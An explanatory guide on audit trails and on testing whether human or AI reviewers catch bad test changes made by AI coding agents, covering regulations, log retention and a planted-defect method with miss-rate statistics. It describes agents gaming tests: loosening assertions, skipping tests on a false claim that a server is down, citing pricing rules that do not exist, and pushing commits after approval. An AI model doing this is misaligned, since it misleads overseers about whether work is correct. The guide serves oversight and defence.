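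SOC 2, the auditing standard that Mirage has to meet, is the least specific. Its change management criterion, CC8.1, calls for a company to authorise, document, test and approve software changes, among other steps. It doesn't require the approver to be a person, so Mirage was able to agree with its auditors that an AI reviewer may approve low-risk changes. The auditor usually examines a period of up to a year and asks for evidence on a sample of changes. A shop that can't show who approved the kettle edit has a problem in the audit even if the price was correct.

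#### Medical products

Makers of medical products in the United States face much stricter rules about the record itself. Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers electronic records required by other Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, such as a device maker's approvals of design changes. It requires a computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail in which later changes don't hide earlier entries, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record.

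Under Part 11, an electronic signature must belong to one person and show their printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. Someone who signs with a password rather than a fingerprint must use two components, such as a user name and a password. For each further signature in the same continuous session, they must use at least one of them again. A click on "Approve" in a browser where Lena logged in that morning would probably not qualify. A device maker therefore usually needs a separate signing step, with the commit hash in the signed text.

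The FDA's guidance on computer software assurance, finalized in September 2025, is less strict about paperwork. It covers software that a manufacturer uses in production or in its quality system, such as a tool that runs tests, but not the software inside the device. The amount of evidence needed depends on the software's intended use and what could go wrong, regardless of who or what wrote it. The FDA encourages manufacturers to use system logs and other digital records instead of screenshots and paper.

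#### Aircraft software

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, comes closest to a rule about test changes. Sion and April cite it because higher software levels require more checks and more independence in those checks. The levels run from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where it could be catastrophic. The standard requires the tests themselves to be checked. At level A, someone other than the author must confirm that the test procedures are correct and that every unexpected result has been explained.

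DO-178C allows a tool to do the equivalent of a person's check. But if nobody verifies the tool's output, the developer first has to *qualify* the tool, which means showing that it does the job reliably. That would be hard for a language model that may produce different verdicts on the same test on different days, so a person will probably have to approve an agent's changes to level A tests for some time.

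### What to keep and for how long

By default, much of the evidence is deleted before an annual audit. According to GitHub's *What are audit logs?*, the log for companies on its enterprise plan covers the last 180 days and keeps Git events, such as pushes, for only seven. Reviews stay with the pull request, but after 180 days the log no longer shows that an administrator switched off the approval rule for an hour. GitHub's CI service normally deletes its logs after 90 days. In 2025, Claude Code deleted conversation transcripts on a developer's computer after 30 days unless the developer changed the setting.

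A company can stream GitHub's audit log to its own storage and keep it as long as it likes. GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise* says that the stream can include agents' session activity, and that a paused stream has a seven-day buffer. If a fault stops the stream for ten days, the first three days of events are lost. After three weeks, everything from the pause is lost, so somebody should get an alert on the first day of a stoppage.

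Keeping everything would be expensive, and most of the data would add little to the audit trail. A team that reviews 60 test changes on each of 250 working days reviews 15,000 a year. At 2 kilobytes each, the approval records would take up 30 megabytes. If each change also has 20 megabytes of CI logs, the logs would take up 300 gigabytes, ten thousand times as much.

| Material | Needed for the auditor's question? | When to delete it |
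|---|---|---|
| Approval record and approved diff | Yes | When the longest rule that applies has run out |
| Failure messages from the old tests | Yes, and they are short | With the approval record |
| Changes to the approval rules, and overrides | Yes | With the approval record |
| Full CI logs | Rarely, once the record holds the results | After the next audit |
| The agent's conversation | Only if the record doesn't give the source of the expected value | After a few months, or later for payments and safety |

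Conversations are also the riskiest material to keep, because they may contain passwords and customers' details. They don't belong in an append-only log, because removing one line breaks the chain of hashes. The team should store conversations separately and put only a link in the approval record, so that deleting a conversation leaves the record intact.

The same applies to prompts in the repository. SLSA allows a team to remove content from the history only for legal or privacy reasons, under a documented process, and recommends that an administrator and a second trusted person do the removal together. In Git, removing content from a commit changes the hash of that commit and every commit after it. If somebody deletes a customer's address from a commit made in March, every approval since then points to a hash that no longer exists in the repository, so the team has to keep a list matching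 the old hashes to the new ones.

### How audit trails fail

An audit trail can look complete without showing that a person approved the change that merged. In the simplest case, the agent pushes another commit after a reviewer approves, so the approved version never merges. Settings can cancel outdated approvals, but they don't repair old records. A script can search for these cases by comparing the commit in each review with the last one before the merge. It should then compare the diffs, because bringing a branch up to date gives it a new hash without necessarily changing what the reviewer approved.

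If the approval record contains only "412 passed" and an auditor who reruns the tests in 2027 gets three failures, the auditor cannot tell why. A library may have changed, a payment provider may have closed its test server, or the program may have been faulty all along. Recording the exact versions of the tools and libraries lets the auditor rule out the first cause. Nobody can bring back the server, so the record should include the original messages between it and the tests. The record should also include any AI reviewer's comments, because the model may have been withdrawn by the time of the audit.

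When agents share an account, the record doesn't show which of them did what. If five agents share the account `shop-bot` and one makes a mistake that may have spread, the team must check the tests of all five. If the password leaks, the team has to shut out all five at once and can't tell the intruder's commits from the agents'. Separate accounts solve most of this. Where a platform makes separate accounts awkward, the software that runs the agents can write a unique number for each session into the record.

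A team can check its audit trail for faults before an auditor does. It can pick ten test changes that merged about a year ago and ask someone who worked on none of them to find out who approved each one, which version they approved, and why. The trail has a gap if that person has to ask a colleague because the records don't contain the answer.

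## Checking that the approval step catches bad changes

A complete audit trail shows who approved each test change, but not how many bad changes they approved, because the repository records an approved bad change the same way as a good one.

The rejection rate doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose reviewers handle 1,000 test changes and reject 20. Perhaps 20 were bad and the reviewers caught them all. Perhaps 200 were bad and they caught one in ten. The rate mixes three unknown quantities:

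rejection rate = (share of bad changes × share of those that reviewers catch) + (share of good changes × share of those that reviewers wrongly reject)

Waiting times and reviewers' own impressions are also poor measures of whether approval catches bad changes, and a flat revert rate can hide missed faults. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent and were often highly confident while missing its silent defects. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that itself needs testing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring what people detect and how well they intervene,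 not just whether an approval button exists.

### Inserting prepared bad changes

A team can check the approval step directly by deliberately putting bad test changes into the normal queue and counting how many the reviewers stop. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb suggest something similar for AI reviewers, because their records of real reviews don't show which defects were there to find. Nobody seems to have published an experiment like this on how people in a working team approve test changes.

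*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) offers a good model for preparing the changes, although it tested AI agents rather than people. Its 30 pull requests, made in copies of ten open-source projects, each added a small, plausible feature in the project's own style. Twenty-five contained planted defects and five were clean. Each defect's scoring rule was written before the pull request, then checked to confirm that it found the defect in the changed code but not in the original.

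A team could run its own test like this:

1. *Get consent.* Tell reviewers that prepared changes will appear over the next three months, but not which ones or when. Agree that the results won't count in anyone's performance review.
2. *Have someone outside the review rota prepare the changes.* They take ordinary test changes and plant one defect in each. They also prepare some clean changes, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
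3. *Write down what counts as a catch.*
4. *Run the automatic checks first.* Record any change they stop, and send reviewers only the rest. The result then shows what people add.
5. *Block the merge*, whatever the reviewer decides.
6. *Tell the reviewer the result* straight after the decision, and close the pull request.

For the online shop, the set might include these:

| Prepared change | What counts as a catch |
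|---|---|
| Loosens the kettle test from `== 108` to `> 0`, to make it "less brittle" | The reviewer blocks it because the test no longer checks the price |
| Skips a refund test because the payment provider's server "is down", when it is running | The reviewer asks for proof or finds that the server is up |
| Changes 108 to 103 and cites a pricing rule that doesn't exist | The reviewer looks for the rule and blocks the change |
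| Correctly updates a date format (clean) | None; blocking it is a false alarm |

Getting reviewers' consent before testing them with deliberately bad changes is more than a courtesy. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent faulty patches to the Linux kernel project without telling its maintainers. The following April, kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman barred the university from contributing. A general warning may make reviewers more careful than usual and so slightly inflate the test result, but secrecy would do a team more harm.

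Whatever stops a prepared change from merging must not reveal that the change is prepared. The shop could add a required check called `merge-hold` to every pull request. After the right people have approved, the check would use a list stored outside the repository to pass real changes and hold prepared ones. It belongs in the "Always" ruleset, because the on-call lead can bypass the other one. The shop should also add a note to the approval log afterwards, or an auditor may mistake a prepared change for a real one.

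A check of the approval step should score whether reviewers notice a defect separately from whether they block it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gave AI reviewers patches that looked plausible but were wrong. In 163 reviews, the model named a specific functional concern and passed the patch anyway; in 106, it raised no concern. People can also write down a doubt and then approve. If this happens often, the team needs a firmer rule about doubts, but if reviewers never noticed the defects, they need to change how they read.

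### What airports have learned from false threats

For years, airports have tested X-ray screeners with threat image projection, a system that inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images, and cites earlier studies with rates of about 80% to 90%. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

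The real detection rate is probably lower, because some of the images are too easy. When 51 screeners rated 600 of them, they judged 34% unrealistic. A typical complaint was about a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. Screeners found fault with 65% of the images that showed a threat among loose items in a tray, but with only 8% of those that showed one inside a bag. A pull request that contains only a loosened assertion is probably too easy in the same way. It's better to plant the defect in a pull request that also contains ordinary changes.

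Screeners have done much worse in tests with real objects. According to Good Morning America, undercover teams at US airports once got weapons or explosive materials past screeners in 95% of attempts, and results in a later round were better but still poor. The two kinds of test aren't directly comparable, since undercover testers try to beat the whole checkpoint, not just the person at the X-ray screen. Still, a high score on inserted images isn't proof that screeners will catch real threats.

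Who runs the test also affects the score. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examines covert tests that local airport staff organised. Officials reported that screeners at 40 airports did worse when an outside contractor ran the same kind of test. They suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret, and staff at 7 of the 10 airports GAO contacted had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. A small software team has the same problem because reviewers know how their colleagues write, so someone from another team should prepare the changes.

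GAO also found that as many as 14% of airports had sent in no image-projection results for a whole year, and that nobody analysed the results nationally. A later GAO audit, summarised by HSToday, found that the tests had improved but a new process for fixing the weaknesses they exposed had not fully worked.

#### Whether planted changes sharpen reviewers

People tend to miss things that rarely appear. In laboratory searches where at most one image in ten contains a target, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of the targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Planted targets can help. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a rare letter among similar ones. The students found more of the rare letters when the researchers mixed in extra trials with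 known targets. But when there were two letters to find and the extra trials contained only one of them, the students didn't get better at finding the other.

Planted targets may also lead to more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) compared planting targets with having two people examine every image, using simulated tumours in one of their two experiments. With planted targets, participants found more real targets but also reported more that weren't there, and the researchers found no convincing improvement in participants' ability to tell whether a target was present.

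These results come from visual search, not code review, so they are only suggestive, but they are still a reason to vary the planted defects. If a team plants only skipped tests, its reviewers may get better at spotting those but not at spotting loosened assertions.

### What 30 prepared changes can show

If reviewers stop all 30 prepared bad changes, their true miss rate could still be about 10%. At that rate, they would stop all 30 by luck with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The exact 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%. For any test with no misses, 3 divided by the number of changes approximates this limit well.

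If reviewers miss 6 of the 30, the estimated miss rate is 20%. The 95% interval, calculated with Wilson's method, which suits small samples, runs from about 10% to 37%. Larger tests narrow the range slowly:

| Misses | Estimated miss rate | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 0% | At most 10% |
| 6 of 30 | 20% | 10% to 37% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | At most 3% |
| 20 of 100 | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| 0 of 300 | 0% | At most 1% |
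| 60 of 300 | 20% | 16% to 25% |

At 15 minutes a review, 30 changes take seven and a half hours of reviewers' time and 300 take 75 hours. Most teams will have to review about 30 at a time and add up the results over a year.

Small tests are even weaker when a team splits the results by defect type or reviewer. If the 30 changes cover five kinds of defect equally, each kind has only six changes, and missing none of the six is still consistent with a true miss rate as high as 39%. If a reviewer misses one of three prepared changes, their true miss rate could be anywhere from 6% to 79%, so the team can't use the test to rank reviewers. A fall from 6 misses in one quarter to 2 in the next is also weak evidence of improvement, because a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four if nothing had changed.

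The miss rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real bad changes got through. Suppose that during the test, reviewers rejected 24 real changes that proved to be bad. If reviewers catch 80% of bad changes, there were about 30 in total and 6 got through. With the miss rate's limits of 10% and 37%, the number that got through could be from about 3 to 14. This assumes that real bad changes are as easy to spot as planted ones, and the airport results suggest they may be harder.

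### Indirect measures

Prepared changes contain only defects that somebody thought of. Four other measures can pick up real ones:

| Measure | What distorts it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Second review of a random sample of merged test changes | The second reviewer may miss the same faults | Hide the first decision |
| Tests later found to be wrong | Somebody has to come across them, and recent changes have had less time | Compare changes of the same age |
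| Production faults that a removed or weakened test would have caught | They are few, and may appear months later | Rerun the old tests after every production fault |
| Change in mutation score over months | The program changes too | Compare only code that is the same on both dates |

The second review is the most useful of the four, because it doesn't depend on a fault causing trouble first. The team should sample approved and auto-approved changes separately. Suppose a second reviewer examines 100 auto-approved changes and finds 3 that should not have merged. The estimated rate of bad changes is 3%, with limits of about 1% and 8%. A team that auto-approves 10 changes a day, or 2,500 a year, would then merge about 75 bad ones a year, though the figure could be as low as 25 or as high as 210. The true number is probably higher than the estimate, since second reviewers miss things too. Chen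 and Howe cite earlier work in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets.

When a fault reaches production, the team can restore the earlier version of each test changed in the past year and run it on the faulty program. If the original kettle test fails on a pricing fault that the loosened version missed, somebody approved a change they should have rejected.

Researchers have traced missed faults back to reviews in a similar way. In *Which bugs are missed in code reviews*, Khoshnoud, Rezaei Nasab and colleagues (2022) classified bugs that were found after pull requests had merged. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews in the Chromium OS project that had caught a security defect with 374 that had approved a change later linked to one. The share of misses in this sample (374 of 890, or 42%) can't be used as reviewers' miss rate, because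 the catches came from a keyword search and the misses from bug reports, and neither method finds everything. Both groups also leave out defects that nobody has discovered yet.

A mutation score can rise because authors are writing better tests, even if approvers catch no more bad changes than before. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) reports that Google shows some of the planted faults that survive the tests to both a change's author and its reviewers. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) reports that the more of these faults Google's developers acted on, the fewer survived in their later changes.

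### Changing the rule in response

No study gives thresholds for tightening or relaxing an approval rule. A team should choose its own before the test, so that nobody can pick thresholds afterward to excuse a disappointing result.

A kind of change can move to auto-approval if a mistake in it would do little harm and a large second review finds almost nothing wrong. If the shop reviewed 300 merged tests of date formats a second time and found no bad ones, probably no more than about 1% of such tests are bad, apart from any that both reviewers missed. A low rejection rate isn't enough, because inattentive reviewers also reject few changes. The shop should keep reviewing a sample of these changes after it stops requiring approval.

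Stricter review is justified when even the lower limit of the estimated miss rate is above what the team can accept. If the team accepts a miss rate of up to 5%, 6 misses in 30 is a clear failure, since the lower limit is 10%. For a payment test, a single miss is worth investigating.

The remedy depends on why reviewers missed the defects. If they didn't notice a loosened assertion, they may need a list of changed assertions, or they may need to read the tests first. According to slides by Bacchelli, reading tests first made reviewers 250% more likely to find a bug in a test. If reviewers saw that a test's expected price had changed but didn't know the pricing rule, the change should go to someone who knows it. If most misses happened on busy days, the team should reduce reviewers' workload first. Adding a second approver will achieve little if both people tend to miss the same changes.

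A team can drop human approval for a kind of change if automatic checks catch the same faults. Step 4 of the test provides evidence of whether they do. If someone prepares 60 bad changes of one kind, trying a different trick in each, and the checks stop all 60, then at most about 5% of such changes are likely to get past the checks, which leaves little for an approver to catch. Edits to expected values will rarely qualify, because automatic checks can't determine what the shop has decided to charge.

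In a worse result, 30 bad changes get past the checks and reviewers stop none of them. The approval step then takes time and gives false confidence. For low-risk changes, the team can drop the step and use the time to improve the checks. For payments, the team has to fix the step and test it again, and an outside rule may require a person's approval anyway. The test is also worth repeating when the team switches to a new agent or model, which may make mistakes its reviewers haven't seen before.
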